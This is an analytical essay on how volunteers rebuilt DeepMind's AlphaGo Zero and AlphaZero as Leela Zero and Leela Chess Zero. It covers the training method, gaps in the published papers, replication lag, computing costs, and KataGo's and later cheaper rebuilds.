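# Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero as case studies in the diffusion of AI capabilities

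## What DeepMind published and what the volunteers rebuilt

Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero are free programs that play Go and chess better than any human. Volunteers started them in October 2017 and January 2018 as copies of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind had described both in papers but had not released the code or the trained networks. The volunteers worked from the papers, pooled their computers for the training and gave the results away. The two projects are therefore a fairly clean example of diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others.

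Go is a game for two players who place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced on 18 October, learned only from self-play (games against itself), beginning with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the accompanying paper (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), reported that after three days of training the program won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. After 40 days, a larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

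AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The December 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave the full account in *Science* a year later and reported a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

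AlphaGo Zero was easier to imitate than the older AlphaGo, partly because it didn't use human games. In May 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who already had a strong Go program called Leela, remarked in a mailing-list thread, Yamashita's *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (2017), that DeepMind had trained the older AlphaGo's judgement of positions on more data than was publicly available. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, and any computer can generate its training games, given enough time. It was also a simpler program. The older AlphaGo had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions, hand-written input features, and fast simulated playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, took little more than the recent positions of the stones as input and used no playouts. Imitators therefore had less to copy, and they mainly needed computing power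 rather than data.

### The training loop

The central component is a neural network with weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a board position s and outputs a pair (**p**, v). The vector **p** gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In AlphaZero a draw counts as 0.

The network can choose moves on its own, but most of the strength comes from looking ahead. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a fixed number of simulations from the current position: 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training, 800 in AlphaZero's. Each simulation follows a line of moves down the tree, at every position taking the move a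 with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has taken it, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much to explore. U is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

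At the end the visit counts, rescaled to sum to 1, give a new set of move probabilities **π**. (An exponent, the "temperature", controls how strongly **π** favours the most visited move.) These are usually much better than the network's raw **p**, and the whole method runs on that gap. The program plays a game against itself, drawing each move from **π**, and records the result z. Every position becomes a training example (s, **π**, z), and training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

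$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave v as 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term, a cross-entropy, compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. If the search split its visits 70/20/10 over three moves and the network gave them 40/40/20, the term is about 0.99. Its minimum in this case is about 0.80, reached only when the network also gives 70/20/10. The last term penalises large weights, a standard way to guard against fitting the training examples too closely and doing badly on new ones. DeepMind set c to 0.0001 for Go.

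With the new weights, the search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the targets for the next round. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best one. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero and always used the latest weights.

### Disclosed and withheld

An experienced programmer could rebuild most of this from the AlphaGo Zero paper alone. Silver and colleagues described the network layer by layer: 17 input planes showing the stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is, a convolutional layer with 256 filters, 19 or 39 residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them), and separate output branches for **p** and v. They also gave the search formula, the loss, the learning-rate schedule, the amount of random noise that keeps self-play varied, and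 the batch size of 2,048 positions, drawn from the latest 500,000 games. For chess, they added an encoding of the board as 119 planes and of moves as 4,672 possibilities.

DeepMind did not release the code, the weights or the millions of self-play games. The data statement in the AlphaGo Zero paper lists only two public collections of human games, which the team had used for testing. With the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues released an outline of the algorithm in pseudocode and some of AlphaZero's games against other programs. They also declared three patent applications. Yuandong Tian, who worked on a separate reproduction at Facebook, wrote "Impressive Results, No code, No model" on a slide in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*. On another slide, he complained that details were missing from the paper.

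One of those details was the value of c_puct. The AlphaGo Zero paper explains how the team tuned it but doesn't give the result, so the chess volunteers had to guess. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019), they came to think the value in one training run was too low, and the 5.0 they tried in the next "had never really worked". In December 2018 they learned that DeepMind's value was 2.4.

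The volunteers also had trouble with the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks moves. In the AlphaZero preprint, DeepMind wrote that the program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, but also that unspecified settings matched AlphaGo Zero, which switched to the most visited move after move 30. The volunteers kept the randomness on for the whole game and later blamed it for their program's poor endgames. The full paper did not quite settle the matter. In the forum thread *Alphazero news*, Alexander Lyashuk, a chess developer posting as crem, pointed out that the pseudocode had a cut-off at move 30 and the text did not, and asked DeepMind's Matthew Lai which was right.

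### The value of an untried move

Pascutto had spotted another gap five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Q is an average over visits, so a move with no visits has no Q, and the program has to assign it a value, which Go programmers call the first play urgency. The choice matters because the search never visits most legal moves. In a bad position, every move searched so far might score around −0.5. If untried moves count as 0, they all look better than the searched ones, and the search spends its visits trying one poor move after another. In a good position, where the searched moves score +0.5, the same 0 makes untried moves look bad and the search stays narrow.

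In the May 2017 thread, Pascutto noted that DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper did not address the point. He thought he had once asked Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team, who "politely ignored the question". In October, after reading the new paper, Pascutto (2017) wrote in *Zero performance* that the detail had been missing from the first paper "as well". This is a little unfair to the new paper, since its Methods section sets Q to 0 for every new move, though the paper does not discuss why or how much depends on it.

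The Leela programmers worked out their own rule, which starts an untried move at the value of the position it is played from, minus a penalty that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* justifies the penalty on the grounds that untried moves have low probabilities and are therefore likely to be worse than the tried ones, increasingly so further down the list. In the bad position above, an untried move would start slightly below −0.5 and no longer distract the search.

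Accounts conflict on how AlphaZero valued untried moves. When Leela Chess Zero's developers read the full paper in December 2018, they understood that AlphaZero treated every untried move as a loss, but in their later primer they give the value as 0, a draw. Both accounts may come from the same 0, which means a draw on a scale from −1 to 1 and a loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers spent about ten days testing DeepMind's settings and concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good", though according to the primer, Lc0, the present chess engine, still uses its own rule for untried moves. So the omission led them to run more experiments and probably reduced their engine's playing strength somewhat, but it did not hold up the project.

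### From the paper to Lc0

On 20 October 2017, two days after the announcement, Pascutto told the computer-Go mailing list that he had reconstructed the full network in Caffe, a neural network library, and posted the file. After timing it on a consumer graphics card, he estimated that repeating DeepMind's training would take about 1,700 years and raised the idea of a distributed effort. Within hours, other Go programmers suggested ways to shrink the problem, such as halving the network's depth and width or using a 9-by-9 board. Pascutto added that work on a small network would not be wasted, because its games could later be used to train a bigger one.

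Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, date the first release of Leela Zero to 25 October, one week after the announcement. They call it a "clean room" implementation, meaning its programmers worked from the published description without the original code. The speed reflects both DeepMind's paper and the experience of Pascutto, who had been writing Go software with neural networks and tree search before DeepMind published it.

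Leela Zero corrected a flaw in the AlphaGo Zero design it copied. One plane of AlphaGo Zero's input marks the player to move, with all ones for Black and all zeros for White. Convolutional layers also pad the area around the board with zeros, so the network can detect the edge of the board more easily when Black is to move. Leela Zero adds an eighteenth plane that removes this imbalance.

Pascutto published the code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who distribute a changed version to share its source on the same terms. The documentation describes the format of the training files, which hold the board, the search probabilities and the result, so that outsiders could train their own networks.

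In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish who had built its testing framework, Fishtest, announced Leela Chess Zero. He had in effect fitted Stockfish's chess code into Leela Zero's framework. The developers began with supervised learning (training on existing games) purely to check that the search worked. This confused some early testers in the forum thread *Announcing lczero*, one of whom complained of "stupid mistakes of losing pieces". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, a team around Lyashuk soon rewrote the engine for better performance and called the new version Lc0. Ankan Banerjee wrote the component that runs the network on NVIDIA's graphics cards. The weights are stored in a separate file. Volunteers run a client that downloads the latest network, plays games with it and uploads them to a server, which sends out new weights once enough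 games have come in.

### What others did with it

The open release gave other people what DeepMind had withheld, and they used all of it. Pasqualini and colleagues turned Leela Zero's code into SAI, a research program. They then trained another variant, on a 9-by-9 board, to maximise its points margin rather than its chance of winning, which Go programmers widely believed would fail. It learned to play sensibly but lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, often by overreaching when it could have settled for a narrow win. Tian's team at Facebook used one of Leela Zero's trained networks as a test opponent for its own program. A Leela Chess Zero contributor wrote Ceres, a separate chess engine that runs Leela's networks, and released it at the end of 2020.

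Stockfish's developers used the games to train a neural network of their own. In 2020 they had added an NNUE, or efficiently updatable neural network, which is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor and took over much of the work of judging positions. Shogi programmers had developed the design independently of Leela. Such a network needs a great many positions with good evaluations to learn from, and Leela Chess Zero's volunteers had been generating and publishing those since 2018. Training on data from Leela, a copy of AlphaZero, improved Stockfish, the program DeepMind had beaten to demonstrate AlphaZero. Early in 2021 the two teams issued a joint commitment to "open source chess engines and training tools, and open data", although Leela Chess Zero's developers admitted that April that they had not yet made it more formal.

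## How long the open versions took

Replication lag is the time between the publication of a result and the arrival of a freely available system that matches it to a stated level. The starting point can be when DeepMind first showed that a program could beat a top player, or when it published a method simple enough to copy. The end point can be working code, a win over a professional, or play that no human can match. In Go, these choices give lags ranging from one week to about 26 months.

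### The first wins over a professional

Leela Zero's code came out a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, but its network was still untrained. The first public sign of professional strength came on 15 March 2018, just under five months after the announcement, when the program beat the Korean professional Hajin Lee online. Bonobo (2018), in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS*, listed the hardware as four GTX 1080 graphics cards, and another poster said the program took about ten seconds a move.

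This was a single game, and Lee was not among the world's best players. A poster in an earlier forum thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, had put Lee 574th in the world. AQ, another open-source program, had beaten Lee on one older graphics card twelve days before Leela Zero did. A poster in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) 4p vs. AQ, Sat. 2018-03-03 23:00 UTC* (2018) called that the first win by a free program over a professional on the full board. In the abstract of his talk *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, Pascutto offers Go players only a professional-level sparring partner at home, not a superhuman one.

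### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's AI researchers provided a much firmer end point on 2 May 2018, when they released the code and weights for ELF OpenGo, a reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. Tian and Zitnick (2018) wrote in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that the work had started earlier that year, so it took four months at most. By then the program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players: Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan. It ran on one graphics processor at 50 seconds a move, while the humans had unlimited time. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) later reported the full score in *ELF OpenGo* as 20–0, with five games against each player. They called ELF the first open-source Go program to demonstrate superhuman play convincingly, which seems fair.

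ELF still often misread ladders, which are forced chases across the board that beginners learn to read in their first weeks. In one of the games against the professionals, it played out a ladder in which it was already caught and fell behind, but still won.

The Facebook team also tested ELF against Leela Zero, the strongest program they could freely download, and at first announced a score of 200–0. Leela Zero's developers pointed out a problem with the match, which turned out to be that their program had less time than Facebook intended. With 50 seconds a move for both sides, the score was 198–2. A longer series ended 980–18, a gap of about 700 Elo.

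Within days ELF's network was running inside Leela Zero. The first attempt to convert the weights failed, and Uberdude reported in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights* that the volunteers had to cancel a test match because the converted network was losing so badly. By 4 May they had a working version, as Pascutto reported in the mailing-list thread that Althöfer (2018) had started with *Message by Facebook AI group*. The conversion was possible because both teams had built their networks to DeepMind's published design. Pascutto thanked Facebook for releasing part of its data and remarked that it had "soundly beaten some of their competition in this regard". From then on, anyone with Leela Zero and a good graphics card could play against a superhuman network at home, though it was one that Facebook had trained.

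### When Leela Zero's own network became superhuman

The volunteers also had ELF's networks play games and trained Leela Zero on the results, which gave it targets from a player hundreds of points stronger. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on a later free program called KataGo, Wu (2019) judged that this data probably sped up Leela Zero's learning. A player posting as Uberdude in the forum thread *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo* observed that Leela Zero's newer networks were increasingly playing the same openings as ELF.

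Leela Zero's progress after May 2018 is therefore partly due to Facebook, and nobody ran the same project without ELF for comparison. The volunteers' own achievement is roughly what they had by the end of April 2018, about 7 million self-play games and a program of professional strength. They could probably have achieved more without the bugs that, by Wu's estimate, slowed the first 10–15% of the training run.

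The ELF matches are too imprecise to establish that Leela Zero's April network was already superhuman. ELF's 20–0 score against the four professionals is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true win rate as low as 86%, which would put ELF only about 320 Elo above them. Leela Zero was about 700 Elo below ELF, so it could have been nearly 400 points weaker than the professionals, or level with them if ELF was much stronger than 20 games could show. Elo gaps between programs also don't apply exactly to games against humans.

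The evidence from February 2019 is much better. Uberdude (in *Elf OpenGo paper released*) and other forum members followed a match in which Leela Zero's network number 204 beat ELF's final network 60–34, leaving out two games that a misconfigured computer had probably spoiled. That is a lead of about 100 Elo. Both sides had the same number of search steps per move, which favoured Leela Zero, because its network was by then twice as deep as ELF's and needed at least twice the time. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF's search was worth about 200 Elo, so with equal time Leela Zero might have been 100 points behind instead. But ELF's final network was about 150 points stronger than the one that had beaten professionals 20–0. So even if Leela Zero was 100 points behind the final network, it had caught up with one already shown to be superhuman.

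In February 2019, Tian and colleagues also described Leela Zero as superhuman, but they didn't say when it had become so. The safest statement is that its own network reached that level by that month, 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and quite possibly some time in 2018.

### The longer clock

ELF was released about 26 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Most of that time was a wait for a method that was easier to copy, since DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero until 19 months after the match. The full 26 months is still the relevant measure of how long superhuman Go stayed out of public hands once the world knew it was possible.

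This estimate also covers only free programs. In May 2018 Uberdude ranked Leela Zero behind closed programs such as FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, so a well-funded rival probably took less time to gain the capability than the public did.

The level the open versions reached is also in some doubt. Tian and colleagues called their 20-block network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. DeepMind's 40-day AlphaGo Zero used a network twice as deep. DeepMind never released it, so nobody could check when an open program matched it.

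### Chess: from announcement to first title

Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018, about a month after the AlphaZero preprint, and volunteers began running its self-play games at the end of February. Lystad's *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* put the program's rating at around 2500, ordinary grandmaster level, shortly before its first match against a grandmaster on 22 April. In that match, Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*. He lost all six of the longer games, which started with 15 or 5 minutes per player, and his one win and six draws came in games of a minute or less.

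Other programs were a harder test. Just before the match, Leela Chess Zero had won 4, drawn 3 and lost 13 games against an engine called Scorpio. On 26 April, the chess writer Albert Silver estimated in *Leela Chess Zero: AlphaZero for the PC* (2018) that its rating was about 2700 on a laptop with a fast graphics card. It solved only 41 of 100 easy tactical puzzles, while a weak engine named Firefly solved 94, but it then beat Firefly 10–0. Linscott told Silver that estimates against other engines ranged from 2600 to 2800, compared with about 3300 for Stockfish. The network was still much smaller than DeepMind's, and the training had suffered from "some significant bugs".

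Lc0 did badly in its first season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest between chess programs, but improved quickly. It won the TCEC Cup, a knockout event, in February 2019, and in May it beat Stockfish in the Season 15 final to win its first season title.

It is harder to say when Leela Chess Zero passed AlphaZero, because the two never played. *Leela Chess Zero: A History*, an amateur account by BugMeLater, gives the only specific date, September 2018, when the project released a series of networks as large as AlphaZero's. BugMeLater cites no test to support the date and also names Pascutto as the program's creator, so the date deserves little weight.

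Lc0 and AlphaZero can be compared indirectly through their matches against Stockfish. AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish 8, which Silver and colleagues reported in the preprint, gave it a lead of about 100 Elo, and the later 1,000-game match a lead of about 50. In May 2019, Lc0 beat a version of Stockfish more than two years newer. If that version was at least 100 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8, which is likely, Lc0 had passed AlphaZero by then. This isn't proof, because the hardware, openings and time limits differed from match to match. Lc0 beat Stockfish again in 2020, as Chess.com reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*.

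### Why the chess lag means something different

Someone who only wanted a superhuman chess program gained nothing from the copying. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when engines overtook the best human players to 2006, when the engine Rybka was rated 2902 and the top human 2851. By 2018 Stockfish was free to download, ran on an ordinary computer and was several hundred points stronger than any human, and Leela Chess Zero spent its first year catching up with it.

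So in chess, the copying spread a method. Lc0 eventually edged ahead of Stockfish, but both were far beyond human play by then. Go had no free superhuman program until May 2018, so the copying there gave the public a new ability. The chess dates can't show how long a withheld capability stays withheld. But they are better evidence than the Go dates of how fast volunteers can work, because no company released a stronger network halfway through for the chess volunteers to learn from.

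| Game | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo released, 2 May 2018 | about 26 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero paper, 18 October 2017 | Leela Zero code released, 25 October 2017 | 1 week |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero paper | Leela Zero beats a professional, 15 March 2018 | 5 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero paper | ELF OpenGo released | 6½ months |
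| Go | AlphaGo Zero paper | Leela Zero's own network superhuman, by February 2019 | at most 16 months, with ELF's help |
| Chess | AlphaZero preprint, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero announced, January 2018 | about 1 month |
| Chess | AlphaZero preprint | First match win over a grandmaster, 22 April 2018 | 4½ months |
| Chess | AlphaZero preprint | AlphaZero's strength, September 2018 (untested) to May 2019 (inferred) | 9 to 17 months |
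| Chess | AlphaZero preprint | TCEC Cup, February 2019 | 14 months |
| Chess | AlphaZero preprint | First TCEC season title, May 2019 | 17 months |

The six and a half months to ELF best fit the definition of replication lag, since they run from the paper the programmers copied to a level of play tested against top players. But ELF came from a large company's laboratory, and the volunteers were slower.

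### The two projects today

Leela Zero's training server closed in February 2021. By then Go players had KataGo, which was also free and learned far more efficiently.

Leela Chess Zero is still active and among the strongest engines, although it no longer wins the main title. Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the eighteenth. Lc0 lost all six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to a list by the forum member Uri Blass in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). The last of these finals was under way in September 2025, and Lc0 lost one of its games by running out of time, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 21-30* (2025). It has done better in shorter events, and Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in one of them.

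Lc0's results worsened further in 2026. In January it was last of six in the semifinals of Chess.com's engine championship after 52 games, according to *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (2026). A poster there complained that Lc0 needs about €20,000 worth of graphics cards to match Stockfish on a €500 processor. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Lc0 then missed the final of TCEC's Season 29. It came third in the top division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer called Reckless with 34. Stockfish won the final 59–41 in April.

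Lc0's developers now use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Progress seems to have become harder. In December 2025, a poster in the thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025) passed on a warning that the new network, BT5, was weaker than its predecessor, BT4, and added that it ran at about half the speed.

The project's influence on its main rival, Stockfish, has grown. Stockfish's developers trained version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all re-evaluated by a Leela network.

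## How much computing power the copies needed

Pascutto first estimated that the copying would take 1,700 years. In the documentation of his older program, Leela, he recalls that he started Leela Zero after reading the AlphaGo Zero paper and doing "some maths on the computing power required", which gave him that figure.

### The 1,700-year estimate

Pascutto timed the full-size network on a GTX 1080 Ti, at the time about the best card a home user could buy. It worked through 2,000 batches of eight positions in 93 seconds. AlphaGo Zero evaluates about 1,600 positions for each move of self-play, which is 200 such batches, so the card needed 9.3 seconds a move. DeepMind's machines took 0.4 seconds. DeepMind had generated 29 million games, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves in each:

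$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 9.3\ \text{s} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 1{,}700\ \text{years}$$

Pascutto expected about ten people to join, or "80 if we're very lucky", which would cut the time to between 170 and 20 years. He asked the mailing list to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100.

Pascutto had first guessed only 7 years on one graphics processor (GPU), the equivalent of 64 GPUs running for 40 days. But the 64 GPUs in DeepMind's paper only trained the network, and the self-play ran on a much larger set of machines. At DeepMind's speed of 0.4 seconds a move, one machine would take about 74 years to play 29 million games, so finishing them in 40 days needed around 670 machines at once, each probably with several TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Another poster passed on an estimate of thousands of TPUs, which Pascutto thought made "a lot more sense".

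In the same thread, Álvaro Begué estimated that halving the network's depth and width would cut the computation by about a factor of 8. Halving the depth saves a factor of 2. Halving the width saves a factor of 4, because every filter takes input from every filter in the previous layer, so the computation grows with the square of the width. Pascutto added that 400 search steps a move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would save another factor of 4. Together, these savings would reduce the computing time by a factor of 32, from 1,700 years to 53 on one card, or to about five years for ten volunteers and eight months for 80. Pascutto thought that ten people could get "some results" in a few months, though that is a much lower bar than matching DeepMind.

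He also asked how much Elo the program would lose with a smaller network and a shorter search. In DeepMind's results, the 20-block network stopped at around 4,300 and the 40-block one reached 5,180, but the smaller network had also trained for only three days, so its size can't explain the whole gap. The ELF team's figure for search was 200 Elo per doubling, so a program with 400 steps might play about 400 points worse than the same program with 1,600. Anyone using the finished network can recover most of that loss by letting it search for longer. It matters more whether 400 steps are enough to teach the network better moves. Wu cites informal tests in which the best number for training was not far from AlphaZero's 800, so using 400 probably did fairly little harm.

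Leela Zero began with small networks and moved to larger ones in steps, ending with the full 40 blocks. The volunteers therefore needed the full amount of computation per move only late in the project, when the program already played well.

### Why home computers could do most of the work

Nearly all the computing went into playing games. Pascutto estimated that his graphics card could train a new version of the network in 4.5 hours but would take 8.5 days to play the 400 games needed to test it.

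The games are also easy to divide among volunteers' computers, because a computer needs nothing from the others while it plays. The volunteers' clients contact the server only to download a new network or upload finished games, and Leela Zero's client uploads games one at a time. A 200-move game in its file format is roughly a megabyte of text before compression and, at 9.3 seconds a move, would take about half an hour to play, so an ordinary home connection is more than enough. A slow or unreliable computer does little harm, because training draws on a large pool of recent games and a few from a slightly outdated network make no real difference.

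Training the network is much harder to divide. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the last one produced, and machines that share the job must constantly exchange large amounts of data, which is the main obstacle to decentralised training of language models. Both Leela projects avoided the problem by training on a central server, which was feasible because training was such a small part of the total computing.

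Leela Zero's documentation warns volunteers that a computer without a proper graphics card is probably of no use to the project unless its processor is very recent. It also links to instructions for running the client on V100s, the data-centre cards that Facebook used for ELF OpenGo, through free trials of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Google and Microsoft therefore probably paid for some of the donated computing power.

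### How many games, and how many people

By the end of April 2018, Leela Zero had played 7 million games, about a quarter of DeepMind's 29 million. Leela Chess Zero (LCZero) accumulated games faster. According to LCZero's *lc0 training* (2018), about the first 15 million were used for program development and test runs. The next 52 million trained "test 10", the first series of high-quality networks, which had nearly stopped improving by late August 2018.

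The program's speed gives a rough idea of the computing power used for test 10. LCZero's *Where do I start?* gives about one second a move for test matches with 800 search steps. If training moves took as long, and a game had about 100 half-moves (one player's turn each), the 52 million games took about 165 GPU-years. The volunteers played them in eight months at most, which would mean around 250 cards running continuously. This estimate could easily be several times too high, because a client that plays many games at once uses its card more efficiently than a single match does. If it were three times too high, the number of cards would be about 80, as in Pascutto's lucky case.

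KataGo, whose developers opened its training to volunteers in November 2020, is the best guide to the number of people needed. By autumn 2026, KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors and 106 million games, but only 62 people had contributed in the latest week. The top 15 contributors, 1% of the total, had produced 63% of all the games, and one user supplied 38% of that week's games. Such a project seems to depend more on a few dozen people with a lot of hardware than on a big crowd.

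### KataGo's cheaper training

KataGo began as the work of one programmer, David Wu, using computers from his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Like the Leela programs, it learned from self-play, starting with random moves. Its main run took 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting network won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, a lead of 70 to 95 Elo. Training ELF had taken 74 GPU-years, also on V100s.

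KataGo saves computing power partly by treating the network's two learning tasks differently. The network needs many finished games to learn which games are won, because each game supplies only one result, and the quality of the play matters less. Learning which moves are good requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first guess. AlphaZero's fixed 800 search steps per move were a compromise between these two needs.

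KataGo instead gives a random quarter of the moves a full search, at first of 600 steps, and the rest a fast one of 100. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 steps, so the same computing power yields 2.7 times as many finished games as it would with 600 steps on every move. Only the fully searched moves become training examples, so the program gets a third fewer of them per unit of computing, a modest loss given how many more game results it gets. When Wu switched this feature off in a two-day test run, training took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

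Another change reduces the computation needed by giving the network more to learn from each result. Suppose a program loses because it misjudged its stones in one corner as safe. AlphaGo Zero's network learns only that the position was lost, and it needs many similar games to learn why. But at the end of a game of Go, every point on the board belongs to one player (or, rarely, to both), and the player with more points wins. KataGo's network therefore also predicts the owner of each of the 361 points and the final score. After the loss, its predictions are badly wrong in that corner and roughly right elsewhere, so training corrects its evaluation of the corner. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long, the largest effect of any single change Wu tested.

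The six improvements that Wu measured multiply to a factor of about 9, much less than the factor of 50 between KataGo and ELF. Wu suspected that the short test runs understated the improvements, since several were still becoming more valuable when the runs ended. He attributed some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

### Leela Zero's bill

Wu also compared KataGo with Leela Zero, which gives the best available estimate of how much computing power the Go volunteers used. He rated roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to number 225, together with KataGo and ELF, in about 21,000 games. He then estimated each program's total self-play computation by counting the network evaluations and weighting each by the size of the network.

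KataGo needed about a tenth of Leela Zero's computing to reach the same strength. That puts Leela Zero at around 14 GPU-years on V100s, and the real figure is probably higher. Wu left out the games that ELF's networks had played for Leela Zero, and interpolated some costs because part of the data was no longer online. As in the match against ELF, comparing the programs at equal search steps also favored Leela Zero's deeper networks. Most home graphics cards are slower than a V100, so the volunteers' machines ran for more than 14 years in total.

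Even so, Leela Zero seems to have needed less computing power than ELF. One reason, according to Wu, is that it ran for longer. When 2,000 processors play at once, many games are still in progress with an old network by the time a new one is ready. A project that takes more than a year wastes less computation this way.

| Training run | Processors | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's games on home hardware (2017 estimate) | one GTX 1080 Ti | 1,700 years | 1,700 GPU-years |
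| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 3 to 13 days | 41 to 180 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, Go | 2,000 V100s | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero, Go | volunteers' cards | over a year | 14 GPU-years or more, in V100s (inferred) |
| Leela Chess Zero, test 10 | volunteers' cards | 8 months at most | up to about 165 GPU-years (inferred) |
| KataGo, Go | about 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

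The totals are comparable only to within a factor of several because the processors differ. A V100 runs these networks several times faster than a GTX 1080 Ti, and a TPU is a different kind of chip. AlphaZero's Go total is also uncertain because Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years corresponds to three days on 5,000 TPUs, whereas Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* that the full run took 13 days, or about 180 TPU-years. The drop from ELF to KataGo is the most reliable comparison in the table because both systems ran on V100s and they played each other.

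### Two rebuilds in 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) describes a chess program trained from random play in 2.5 days on eight ordinary gaming cards (RTX 4070 SUPERs). That is about 0.05 GPU-years, a hundredth of AlphaZero's 5 TPU-years for chess, and renting the machine cost $43.20. The price covers only the final run. Braun had also trained four earlier versions and tried many ideas that failed, including a rule for moving to a larger network that once switched to one about 270 Elo weaker than its predecessor.

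Some of KataGo's methods carried over to chess, such as starting with a small network and moving to a larger one, but its mix of fast and full searches did not. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results often become clear earlier, so extra finished games were less useful. In Braun's version, fast searches took 43% of the search effort, on moves that did not count as main training examples. Much of the saving in computing power came instead from engineering, such as running most of the network in 8-bit arithmetic.

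Braun rates the program at 3,251 Elo when it searches 100,000 steps a move, which takes an estimated five seconds or less. The rating comes from matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed limit on the positions it could examine. When that limit was 200,000 positions a move, the program won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19. The program is almost certainly stronger than any human player, though Braun did not test it against people. It did not match AlphaZero's result, because AlphaZero outscored a Stockfish without such a limit. Braun puts the program about 400 Elo below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale and expects further training to add only tens of points. The training method also differed from AlphaZero's. For example, half the self-play games started from interesting positions in earlier games.

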